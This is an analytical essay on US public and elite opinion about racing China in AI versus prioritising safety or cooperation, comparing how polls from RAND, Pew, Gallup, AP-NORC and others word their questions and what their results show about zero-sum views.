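# Public and elite opinion on racing China versus cooperating on AI safety

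## What the surveys ask, and what a zero-sum view is

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. American politicians and executives often describe the relationship as a race. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces that description to 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Pollsters have since asked the public, and less often officials and experts, whether the United States must stay ahead, whether safety rules are worth losing the lead, and whether the two countries should slow down or work together.

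Some advocates read the survey answers as a mandate to beat China, others as a preference for safe AI over fast AI, and others as a wish for both rivalry and cooperation. They disagree partly because the questions often sound alike but measure different things.

### The political setting in 2026

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Transformer, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance", and it calls for fewer regulatory barriers and faster construction of data centres. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain from it, according to an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The report also says that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models now want a slower pace so that regulation can catch up. Dario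 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made that case in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alexandr Wang's statements show how much the debate has shifted. In January 2025, as head of Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

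At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had promised it would meet by November. The two sides had already held a first exchange in the United States in September, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue begins").

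Progress since then has been thin. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump returned announcing "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a National Public Radio report, found no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA could not find that agreement in any written statement from the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and on the day of the meeting Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The second round of the dialogue had not yet taken place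 on 24 November, when Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("what the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") described it as due that month. UDN gave the date as 27 November.

### What "zero-sum" means

The term "zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other does. A contest is zero-sum when the two sides' gains and losses add up to zero in every possible outcome. In chess, for example, one player's win is the other's loss, and no result leaves both better off. A zero-sum view of AI is the belief that any gain for China is an equal loss for the United States, and vice versa.

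Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks this belief has taken over policy debate. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he writes that since 2022 a competitive framework has recast AI development as "a zero-sum contest" in which restraint looks unpatriotic. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" fits this description. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and argue that a race could end with no winner. A rival might overtake the United States, the competition might set off a war, or humanity might lose control of the systems it builds.

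The table below compares a zero-sum view with a mixed one. Each cell gives the value of an outcome to the United States and then to China. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Zero-sum view (US, China) | Sum | Mixed view (US, China) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States leads | +5, −5 | 0 | +5, +1 | +6 |
| Neither country leads | 0, 0 | 0 | +3, +3 | +6 |
| China leads | −5, +5 | 0 | −3, +5 | +2 |
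| An AI disaster harms both | 0, 0 | 0 | −10, −10 | −20 |

The holder of the mixed view wants America to lead, since that outcome has the highest American score, and has reason to fear a Chinese lead, since that outcome harms the United States. But this view is not zero-sum, because the sums range from +6 to −20 and none is zero. The last row, a shared disaster, matters most. A strictly zero-sum view has to count it as a draw, because on that view one side's loss is always the other's gain.

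This changes what each person should want to do. Suppose that racing without restraint gives the United States a 60% chance of leading, China a 20% chance, and disaster a 20% chance. On the zero-sum numbers, racing is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 2 to the United States, which is better than the 0 from an agreement that keeps the two countries level. On the mixed numbers, racing is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, and the agreement is worth 3. If the chance of disaster were only 2% and the chance of an American lead were 78%, racing would be worth 3.1 on the mixed numbers, slightly more than the agreement.

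So a person can hold the racing view, that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can to stay ahead, without believing that the contest is zero-sum, if they think disaster is unlikely. Two people may rank all four outcomes identically and still disagree about slowing down because one puts the chance of disaster at 2% and the other at 20%. People can also disagree about how much a lead is worth. Abiri argues that it is worth little because it does not last, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

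Senior figures hold mixed views. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same interview, covered in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that a rule keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, and has pressed for tighter controls on chip exports, but he also wants the industry to slow down.

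### Five kinds of question

Most survey questions on the subject fall into one of five kinds, and each picks up a different part of the table.

The simplest survey questions are about the importance of leading or competing. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked Americans how important it was for the government to pursue various goals on AI. Slightly under half said competing with other countries like China was "extremely" or "very" important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them extremely important, so the ratings do not show which goal they would give up first.

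Questions about fear of a Chinese lead typically take the form "How worried are you that China will overtake the United States in AI?" A worried answer means that the respondent thinks a Chinese lead would be bad for the United States. It doesn't show how bad they think it would be, or how they think an American lead would affect China.

In a trade-off question, people choose between two goods. In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This is more demanding for respondents than rating importance, but the stated drawback of keeping the rules is slower development. Some respondents will connect slower development with a Chinese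 lead and others will not, so the two groups are in effect answering different questions.

Surveys also measure support for a pause. In April 2023, after an open letter had urged laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months, the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Such questions are usually unclear about who would pause. A unilateral pause, by one country whatever others do, risks giving China the lead, while a mutual pause, by both countries, need not. Pollsters also ask about the pace of development without proposing a remedy. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said that AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Because the question was only about speed, the 64% can't all be counted as supporters of a halt.

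Questions about cooperation differ most in how much respondents must be willing to give up for it. In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, ran a survey experiment that included a fairly demanding question about whether the United States should make a serious effort to work with China against the dangers of an AI arms race, even at the cost of some American advantages. A question about whether the two governments should just talk to each other would probably draw more agreement, but it would reveal less about priorities.

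Fear of a Chinese lead comes closest of the five to testing a zero-sum belief, because it alone links a Chinese gain directly to an American loss. It is still a poor test, since everyone with the mixed view in the table would also answer "worried". Cooperation questions are better at ruling the belief out. If every gain for one side were an equal loss for the other, no agreement could benefit both, and a consistent believer would have no reason to want one. Opposition to cooperation is much weaker evidence for the belief than support is against it, because many people who see a shared danger doubt that China would keep its word.

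A strict test for a zero-sum view would require asking the same person several questions. If China makes a major advance in AI, does the United States end up better off, worse off or about the same? If the United States makes the advance, what happens to China? Could both countries come out ahead, and could both come out behind? The type of advance should also vary, since a Chinese system that finds new medicines would affect Americans differently from one that guides missiles. A zero-sum believer would answer "worse off" in every case, say that one country's losses match the other's gains, and deny that both could win or lose together. Someone who answered "worse off" only for the missiles would have a much more ordinary worry about Chinese weapons.

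### What a percentage is worth

A poll uses a sample to estimate the opinion of a whole population, and the margin of error describes how far the estimate may be from the truth because of chance alone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin for a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and a share near 50%, the margin is about plus or minus three percentage points. Quadrupling the sample halves the margin. Groups within the sample, such as the supporters of one party, have wider margins because they contain fewer people. In the AP-NORC poll, the gap between the 64% who chose "too fast" and the 27% who chose "about right" is far too large for chance to explain. Chance could explain the difference between the shares who rated innovation and competition with China as highly important, which is too small to support an argument.

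The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection. Probability panels, such as those run by NORC and Gallup, come close to this because the pollster recruits members by chance, usually from a list of postal addresses, so nearly every household has a known chance of being included. Opt-in panels, such as YouGov's, consist of people who volunteer to answer surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and past vote. Weighting cannot correct for traits the pollster has not measured, and people who volunteer for online surveys may know more about AI, or like it more, than their neighbours do. Any margin of error for an opt-in panel therefore depends on the weighting having worked. Opt-in panels are still useful, particularly for experiments that compare two wordings within one sample,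 but a level of support found in one opt-in poll is weaker evidence than the same level found in a poll with random selection.

None of these margins covers question wording, which is where a sponsor's interest has the most influence. A sponsor can choose which drawback to mention and which results to publish, so it seldom needs to tamper with the numbers. Both sides of this debate have funders. Transformer reports that the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements warning that the United States was in an AI race with China, and that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The article also discloses that Transformer's own main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk. It therefore helps to read the full question before the headline, and to give extra weight to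 a result that its sponsor would have preferred not to find.

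## The view that Americans want to beat China in AI

Several polls seem to show that most of the public agrees with American officials who call AI a race. The clearest is RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). RAND, a nonprofit institute that advises on public policy, examined whether Americans share the Trump administration's belief that the country must win the competition over AI, and called the answer "a resounding yes".

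### Ratings of an American lead and fear of a Chinese one

RAND surveyed 2,000 people in the spring of 2025 and weighted their answers to represent the population. It asked how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). 72% chose 6 or higher, and 37% chose 10. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, 72% chose 6 or higher and 38% chose 10.

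Other pollsters have found the same fear. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), 75% of adults were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States, and 45% were "extremely" concerned. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the technology trade association commissioned in November 2025, 69% of 1,978 registered voters said they would be concerned if "adversaries like China" were winning the AI race. TechNet wants a single national AI policy and presented the poll as support for one.

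The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, surveyed 2,148 American adults from a probability panel in July 2025. According to its report, *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), 58% called maintaining the American edge in high technology a "very important" goal for relations with China, and 62% said the same of avoiding a military conflict.

These polls differ in sponsor, sample and wording, but in each one that asked about a Chinese lead, roughly seven in ten or more respondents were worried by it. That is good evidence that the worry is real and widespread. RAND went further and concluded that the public seems to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority". Its questions can't support that conclusion, because respondents rated an American lead and a Chinese lead without weighing them against other priorities. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety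 (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey that made 2,702 voters choose between stricter regulation and keeping the lead. A majority preferred stricter regulation, even if it might mean losing the lead.

RAND also reported separately that 72% want America to lead in AI and 72% would be troubled if China did, so the totals don't show how many people gave both answers. The overlap is at least 44% (72 + 72 − 100) and may be much larger. Giving both answers shows a competitive attitude, but people with the mixed view would give them too.

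### Whether the worry concerns China or AI

To help explain the ratings, RAND asked people how familiar they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and self-driving cars. After adjusting for sex, education and age, it found that people more familiar with these applications gave American leadership a higher rating but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead.

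RAND took the link between familiarity with AI and the wish to lead as a sign that many Americans want their country to seize the opportunities of a promising technology, a reason that has little to do with China. It concluded that the fear of a Chinese lead comes from how people see China in general. Familiarity with AI did not change how much people feared a Chinese lead, as it should have if they feared what the technology itself could do in Chinese hands.

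The second inference is plausible, but RAND's evidence for it is weak. Someone can use ChatGPT every day without knowing anything about AI in weapons or hacking, so familiarity with applications is a poor measure of knowledge of the dangers. Knowledge may also alarm some people and reassure others, leaving the average unchanged. RAND's explanation depends on attitudes towards China, but its analysis does not measure them. RAND's chart shows concern rising slightly with familiarity, and RAND does not report testing whether that slope differs from the steeper one for American leadership.

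The Reagan Institute's survey offers some independent support. It asked half of its 1,254 respondents how concerned they were about eleven things China does or might do. The share who were concerned ranged from 71% (China becoming the world's biggest economy) to 82% (its role in the flow of fentanyl). AI was in the middle at 75%, level with China's military build-up and its influence on American universities. With about 630 people answering, the margin of error is around four points, so most of these differences are too small to mean much. Americans who worry about China seem to worry about nearly everything it does, much as RAND supposed. AI stands out a little more in the strongest category of concern, which 45% chose for AI and 39% for the military build-up.

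If RAND is right, concern about Chinese AI should rise and fall with feelings about China. The available trends are compatible with that. The Chicago Council found that the share of Americans who preferred friendly cooperation with China to limiting its power rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. The Reagan Institute's figure for AI fell over a similar period, from 82% in May 2024 to 78% in June 2025 and 75% a year later. But the 2024 question was worded differently, and each yearly drop is small enough to be due to chance.

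RAND also noted that Americans had a strong appetite for Chinese technology. After its release in January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores, and a third of American adults said they used TikTok. The people downloading DeepSeek may not be the people who fear a Chinese lead, so this doesn't prove inconsistency, but it does suggest that the fear is mostly about which country holds power and doesn't put many people off Chinese products.

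### Why Pew found a cooler public

A year after RAND's survey, a much larger one produced a lower number. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from a probability panel between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Pew first asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Three times as many people said China (36%) as said the United States (12%), while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure.

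Pew then asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Only 43% said "extremely" (22%) or "very" (21%) important, while 34% said somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all important (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2026). We might expect more alarm from a public that badly wanted to win and believed it was behind.

Some of the gap between Pew's 43% and RAND's 72% comes from how the two organisations asked the question and counted the answers. RAND labelled only the two ends of its scale, so respondents had to decide what a 6 or a 7 meant. It then counted everyone above the midpoint, including people who may have been only mildly in favour. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) labelled every answer, and Pew's headline figure leaves out the third of respondents who chose "somewhat important". RAND published the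 share at each point on its scale, so readers can see how much its result depends on the cutoff.

| Answers counted as "important" | Share |
|---|---|
| Pew: extremely important | 22% |
| RAND: 10 | 37% |
| Pew: extremely or very important | 43% |
| RAND: 9 or 10 | 44% |
| RAND: 8 or higher | 56% |
| RAND: 7 or higher | 65% |
| RAND: 6 or higher | 72% |
| Pew: at least somewhat important | 77% |
| RAND: 5 or higher | 85% |

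Either survey can show that a minority or a large majority cares about American leadership, depending on which answers count as caring. If Pew's "somewhat" corresponds to the middle of RAND's scale and a little above it, the two surveys found much the same opinions.

Format probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The surveys would match only if people who answered 8 to RAND would have answered "somewhat" to Pew, which seems unlikely. The gap between the shares choosing the top answer, 37% for RAND and 22% for Pew, is also wide. People tend to choose the ends and middle of numerical scales, and in RAND's survey 37% chose 10 but 7% chose 9, while 13% chose 5 but 3% chose 4. Some people who chose 10 may therefore have simply meant "yes, important". Unlike Pew's labels, RAND's label for 10 also mentioned the national interest, which could have prompted people to think about security.

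Opinion may also have changed in the meantime, but probably not by much, since the Reagan Institute's series fell only three points over the same year. Question order doesn't help explain the gap either. Pew asked about American leadership right after asking who was ahead, and thinking about China presumably made respondents more competitive, if it had any effect.

In both the RAND and Pew surveys, men rated American leadership in AI as more important than women did, and people with less education rated it lower. In Pew's survey, 50% of men and 36% of women called it extremely or very important, as did 50% of people with a bachelor's degree and 39% of those without one. These shared patterns make it more likely that the two surveys measured the same attitude on different scales. A fair estimate is that about four in ten Americans feel strongly that their country should lead in AI, another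 third think it would be good, and around a fifth are indifferent. On that estimate, most Americans want their country to lead, but probably fewer than half think it vital.

### Support for keeping chips from China

Support for a policy is a firmer test than ratings of whether people want to hold China back, because people can give a rating without committing to anything. The main policy is export control. American companies such as Nvidia design the best of the specialised chips that advanced AI systems run on, and the US government limits which of these chips China may buy.

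Support for such limits is well established. In November 2024, a Morning Consult poll of 4,005 adults for TechNet found that 62% favoured banning exports of AI products to hostile countries, according to Axios. The Chicago Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), a report on two surveys from that spring, found that support for banning sales of "sensitive high-tech products" to China was about the same as the year before. Two other polls asked specifically about AI chips. American Compass, a conservative think tank that campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, sponsored the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), for which YouGov interviewed 1,000 registered voters in early May. *Export Control Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that researches and polls on advanced AI, reports the answers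 of 1,023 likely voters on a single day in June.

| Poll | What respondents chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council, spring 2026 | Favouring or opposing a ban on sales of sensitive high-tech products to China | 69% favour |
| American Compass, May 2026 | Selling China the most advanced AI chips, less advanced ones only, or none | 58% none, 33% less advanced only, 9% most advanced |
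| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Restricting chip sales for national security, or helping American companies sell more | 64% restrict, 25% sell |
| Reagan Institute, June 2026 | Supporting or opposing a deal that eases limits on technology with military uses | 48% support, 44% oppose |

The 58% support for a complete ban is the most striking of these figures, and it is the result the sponsor wanted. American Compass published the full wording of the question, so readers can judge how much the wording contributed to the result. Respondents first read that the United States was "far ahead of China" in AI chips. They then read one argument for selling, that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market, and one for prohibition, that the United States should keep the biggest possible lead. The argument for prohibition also included a rebuttal, that China would never let an American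 company control its market, while the argument for selling included none. A second question then offered a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, with one argument for it and one against.

That design leans somewhat towards a ban. The poll let people who had chosen prohibition soften their answer, and 58% of the whole sample still wanted no sales at all. That figure might be lower in a differently worded poll, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain why only 9% wanted to sell China the best chips. The Chicago Council's survey of a probability panel, which presented no arguments, also found a large majority for restrictions.

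The AI Policy Institute's poll asked about three bills before Congress. One would make chip exporters add security checks, another would press allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and the third would give Congress more oversight of exports. Between 60% and 66% of respondents supported each bill, between 13% and 15% opposed it, and more than a fifth were unsure. The questions described what each bill would do and gave no argument against it, which usually raises support.

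In the same poll, 67% of voters said the first goal of American AI policy should be keeping powerful AI away from "America's enemies", while 21% chose encouraging innovation so that American companies could develop AI faster. "Enemies" is a loaded word, and *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's press release, replaced it with "adversaries". Even allowing generously for the wording, these voters seem keener to deny China the technology than to speed up development at home. Washington has at times taken the opposite approach. The Trump administration wants faster development and, as the Chicago Council notes, decided to allow sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to Chinese customers, though restrictions on the Chinese side had blocked those sales as of May.

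Support for export controls weakens when China offers something in return for easing them. The Reagan Institute asked about a trade deal in which the United States would ease its limits on selling advanced technology "that could have military uses", and China would provide rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. Opinion was about evenly split, with 48% in support and 44% opposed, a difference within the margin of error for a half sample. Only 15% supported the deal strongly. Many people who tell pollsters that such technology should not go to China would apparently consider selling it for the right return. They seem to treat it as a valuable asset, which fits badly with the idea that a majority sees technology sales to China as unacceptable on any terms.

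People also want controls for different reasons. In the American Compass survey, 32% said winning the AI race with China was very important and 18% said it was somewhat important, for a total of 50%. (The report's summary gives 54%, but the answers in its chart add up to 50%, and its text elsewhere describes an even split.) Since 58% wanted a complete chip ban, at least 8% of the sample wanted the ban without thinking it important to win the race.

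### Fear of a Chinese lead and a zero-sum view

These polls show that most Americans would dislike a Chinese lead in AI and want to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. None of the questions described so far measured whether Americans see every Chinese gain as an American loss, and the most relevant evidence mostly suggests that they do not.

*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,400 US residents on zero-sum thinking in general, which it defines as the belief that gains for one person or group tend to mean losses for others. Zero-sum thinkers were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, usually left-wing causes, and tighter limits on immigration, usually a right-wing one. The trait therefore does not belong to one political camp, and a hawkish answer about China does not show that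 someone has it.

YouGov's *Zero-Sum Thinking* (2025) asked 1,134 adult citizens from its opt-in panel whether they agreed with several zero-sum statements. About a third (32%) agreed that life is so devised that "when somebody gains, others have to lose", and 56% disagreed. Similarly, 36% agreed that if someone gets richer, somebody else gets poorer, and 29% agreed that life is like a tennis match, in which one person wins only when others lose. These answers suggest that zero-sum thinking is a minority view when people are asked about it directly. But the statements are about people rather than countries, and someone who rejects all of them may still see relations between great powers as zero-sum.

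The closest thing to a zero-sum question about China and AI comes from American Compass, which asked the 909 respondents who wanted to ban some or all chip sales which argument they found most compelling. One option was that the United States was in a race and that "anything we sell to China helps them and hurts us". Only 17% of those who wanted a total ban and 18% of those who would allow less advanced chips chose it, or about 16% of the full sample. Among supporters of a total ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 18% chose the argument that China steals technology from American companies and then pushes them out. Respondents could pick only one argument, so some who chose another may also have agreed with the zero-sum one. Still, these respondents were the most likely to accept it, and more than four in five did not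 choose it.

When another question in the same survey asked how important it was to win the AI race, 25% of respondents chose the answer that AI is not a race and "everyone benefits from technological progress". Some of them may have agreed with only one of those two claims, but 25% is a large share for an answer that rejects the question's premise.

Americans also seem to accept that both countries can lose. In the Chicago Council's 2026 surveys, 72% said that American tariffs on Chinese goods had been bad for China's economy, and 66% said they had been bad for the American economy. On a strictly zero-sum view of trade, harm to China would have benefited the United States. These views may not carry over to AI, because people can see what tariffs do to prices, while the effects of a Chinese advance in AI are harder to observe. Many Americans also see room for mutual gains. In the American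 Compass survey, 66% wanted President Trump to seek a deal with China that would increase economic cooperation, while 12% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further. China Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that in a survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, 65% backed "joining forces to drive technological innovation that benefits both countries and the world". That wording assumes that such innovation exists, so the result is better evidence that people like the idea than that they think it realistic.

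When Pew asked how AI's benefits would be distributed among countries, 51% of respondents expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expected it to narrow the gap. Expecting a wider gap does not imply a zero-sum view, because every country could gain while rich ones gain more.

American Compass also came close to a strict test in one respect, because it asked voters to rate from 1 to 4 how much Chinese progress in AI concerned them in each of six areas: hacking, surveillance, superintelligence, the military, manufacturing and biological research. In every generation, net concern (the share concerned minus the share unconcerned) was lower for biological research than for hacking, surveillance or the military. Someone who saw every Chinese gain as an American loss would not make that distinction. Still, in every generation but the youngest, more people were concerned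 about Chinese biological research than were not. Some of them may have believed that a Chinese medical breakthrough would leave Americans worse off, and others may have been thinking of biological weapons.

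## The view that Americans put safe AI ahead of beating China

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but most of the questions behind that finding don't make people choose between leading and other goals. Advocates of regulation prefer polls that make people choose between speed and care. In the main polls of that kind, more people have chosen care, and the advocates conclude that the public has heard the warning about China and rejected it. The preference for care is well established, but whether it shows that people rejected the warning depends a great deal on what the pollsters told them about China.

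### The polls that make people choose

The best-known result comes from a nationally representative survey of adults that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted to keep the government's safety and security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules and 11% were unsure.

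In the same survey, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% accepted slower progress for the sake of rules, at least 59% of adults (80 + 79 − 100) must have accepted this and also called an American lead important. In a later survey by Pew Research Center (2026), a similar share, 77%, called American leadership at least somewhat important.

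As its name suggests, the Special Competitive Studies Project cares about strategic competition, so it would hardly have hoped to find 80% support for slower development. That makes the figure more credible than if it came from a group that campaigns for regulation.

Gallup also found that 30% of those who chose rules trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who chose speed. People's answers seem to follow how they feel about AI, much as RAND thought fear of a Chinese lead follows how people feel about China. If both interpretations are right, the same person can easily distrust both AI and China.

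Fox News (2025) got nearly the same split by a different method. From 12 to 15 December 2025, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,001 registered voters picked at random from a national voter file. Asked what the top priority of American AI policy should be, 80% chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", while 19% chose "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". The firms rotated the order of the two options. Fox News reported majorities for caution "across the board".

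Between 3 and 7 April 2026, Change Research asked a blunter question, presenting the possible loss of the lead to China as the downside of stricter rules. Swartz reports that a majority favored stricter rules but doesn't say how large it was, and the company keeps the percentages in a data portal that requires an account. Republican support may have been near 50%, since he writes only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a similar poll of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, Change Research had presented the downside as a loss of global competitiveness for American companies. Majorities in both parties favored stricter rules then too.

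AP-NORC's poll of September 2026 is often listed with these polls, but it did not ask anyone to choose between safe AI and beating China. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow. Of the six government goals in the Los Angeles Times account, competing with China came last. Slightly under half called it highly important, against about eight in ten for human control over AI and for protecting American workers. But many people must have rated both competition and human control highly. If the figures were 80% for human control and, say, 48% for competition, the overlap would be at least 28%.

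Americans held this preference before the Trump administration argued against it. TIME reported on a late June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute of 1,040 people, representative by education, sex, race and past vote, with a stated margin of error of 3.4 points. In it, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". In the institute's earlier polls, 82% wanted to slow AI down because it might cause a catastrophe, and 8% wanted to speed it up. Those shares are within two points of Gallup's, though the polls' sponsors lean in opposite directions.

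### When a Chinese lead is the price

Gallup's two options do not mention China, and neither do those in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, which asked about companies. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to go fast, even if that led to mistakes.

Fox did name China, but only in the option for speed, which presented rapid advancement as a way to stay ahead of it. The careful option did not mention the lead, so a voter could choose it while believing that the United States would stay ahead anyway, or that careful development is the better way to stay ahead. The phrase "maintain a global lead" also implies that the United States is ahead, which few Americans believe. Three times as many of Pew's respondents put China ahead as put the United States ahead.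 Someone who thinks the lead is already gone may see little sense in voting to maintain it.

In a survey for Napolitan News Service (2026), the pollster Scott Rasmussen asked 1,000 registered voters online, on 9 and 10 March 2026, whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation or imposing strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Of those surveyed, 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% said strict regulation was, and 23% were not sure.

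The table compares these results. Its last column leaves out people who were unsure, because pollsters differ in how readily they accept that answer.

| Poll | How China enters the choice | Care | Speed | Care, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | It does not | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 (Axios) | It does not | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Speed keeps the US ahead of China | 80% | 19% | 81% |
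| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, second question (TIME) | Speed gives the US a decisive advantage over China | 50% | 23% | 68% |
| Rasmussen, March 2026 (Napolitan News Service) | Strict rules might give China the lead | 43% | 33% | 57% |

Care leads in every row, by 71 points in the top row and 10 in the bottom row. The 10-point lead is probably not due to sampling error. The margin of error on the gap between two answers to one question is 1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²)/*n*), where *p* and *q* are the two shares and *n* is the number of respondents. With shares of 43% and 33% and 1,000 respondents, it is 5.4 points, if we treat an online sample with quotas as random.

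The whole drop from 90% to 57% shouldn't be attributed to the mention of China, because Rasmussen also asked which course was riskier rather than which policy people wanted. His wording named a bad outcome for strict regulation, a Chinese lead, but none for limited regulation, so respondents had to imagine for themselves what careless companies might do. Regulation still came out ahead, even though the wording was less favorable to it than an advocate would have chosen. Rasmussen's result doesn't contradict Change Research's majority either. If Change Research pressed its respondents to pick a side, the comparable figure from Rasmussen is the 57% of those with a view, which is also a majority.

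These polls also differ in how they described regulation. Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules versus *reducing* them. Many people dislike giving up a protection they believe they have, even if they would not have asked for it. Yet TIME noted in 2024 that the United States had no comprehensive regulation of AI. Change Research asked about stricter rules and Rasmussen about strict ones, which are closer to what Congress would have to vote on. Gallup notes that it did not explore which rules people wanted to keep.

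None of the pollsters said how much slower development would be, or how far behind China the United States might fall. The 80% could therefore include both people who imagined a three-month delay and people who imagined a ten-year one, who were in effect answering different questions.

### What the cautious option offers

The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll shows how a sponsor's wording can make caution attractive even to people who mainly fear China. One question defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. On another, 50% thought the United States should use its advantage in the AI race to stop *any* country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements. Only 23% preferred to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China. The cautious option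 in that question depends on an American lead and uses it to restrain other countries. In the same poll, 63% wanted to ban the export of powerful models to possible adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. The poll is real evidence that voters dislike the idea of rushing to build powerful AI, but poor evidence that they would let China win.

Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME that people wanted neither to stop AI nor to let industry do as it likes, and that they overwhelmingly chose a third option, development with guardrails, "when we present that in the polling". That condition matters because the institute's later work shows how much results depend on the options offered.

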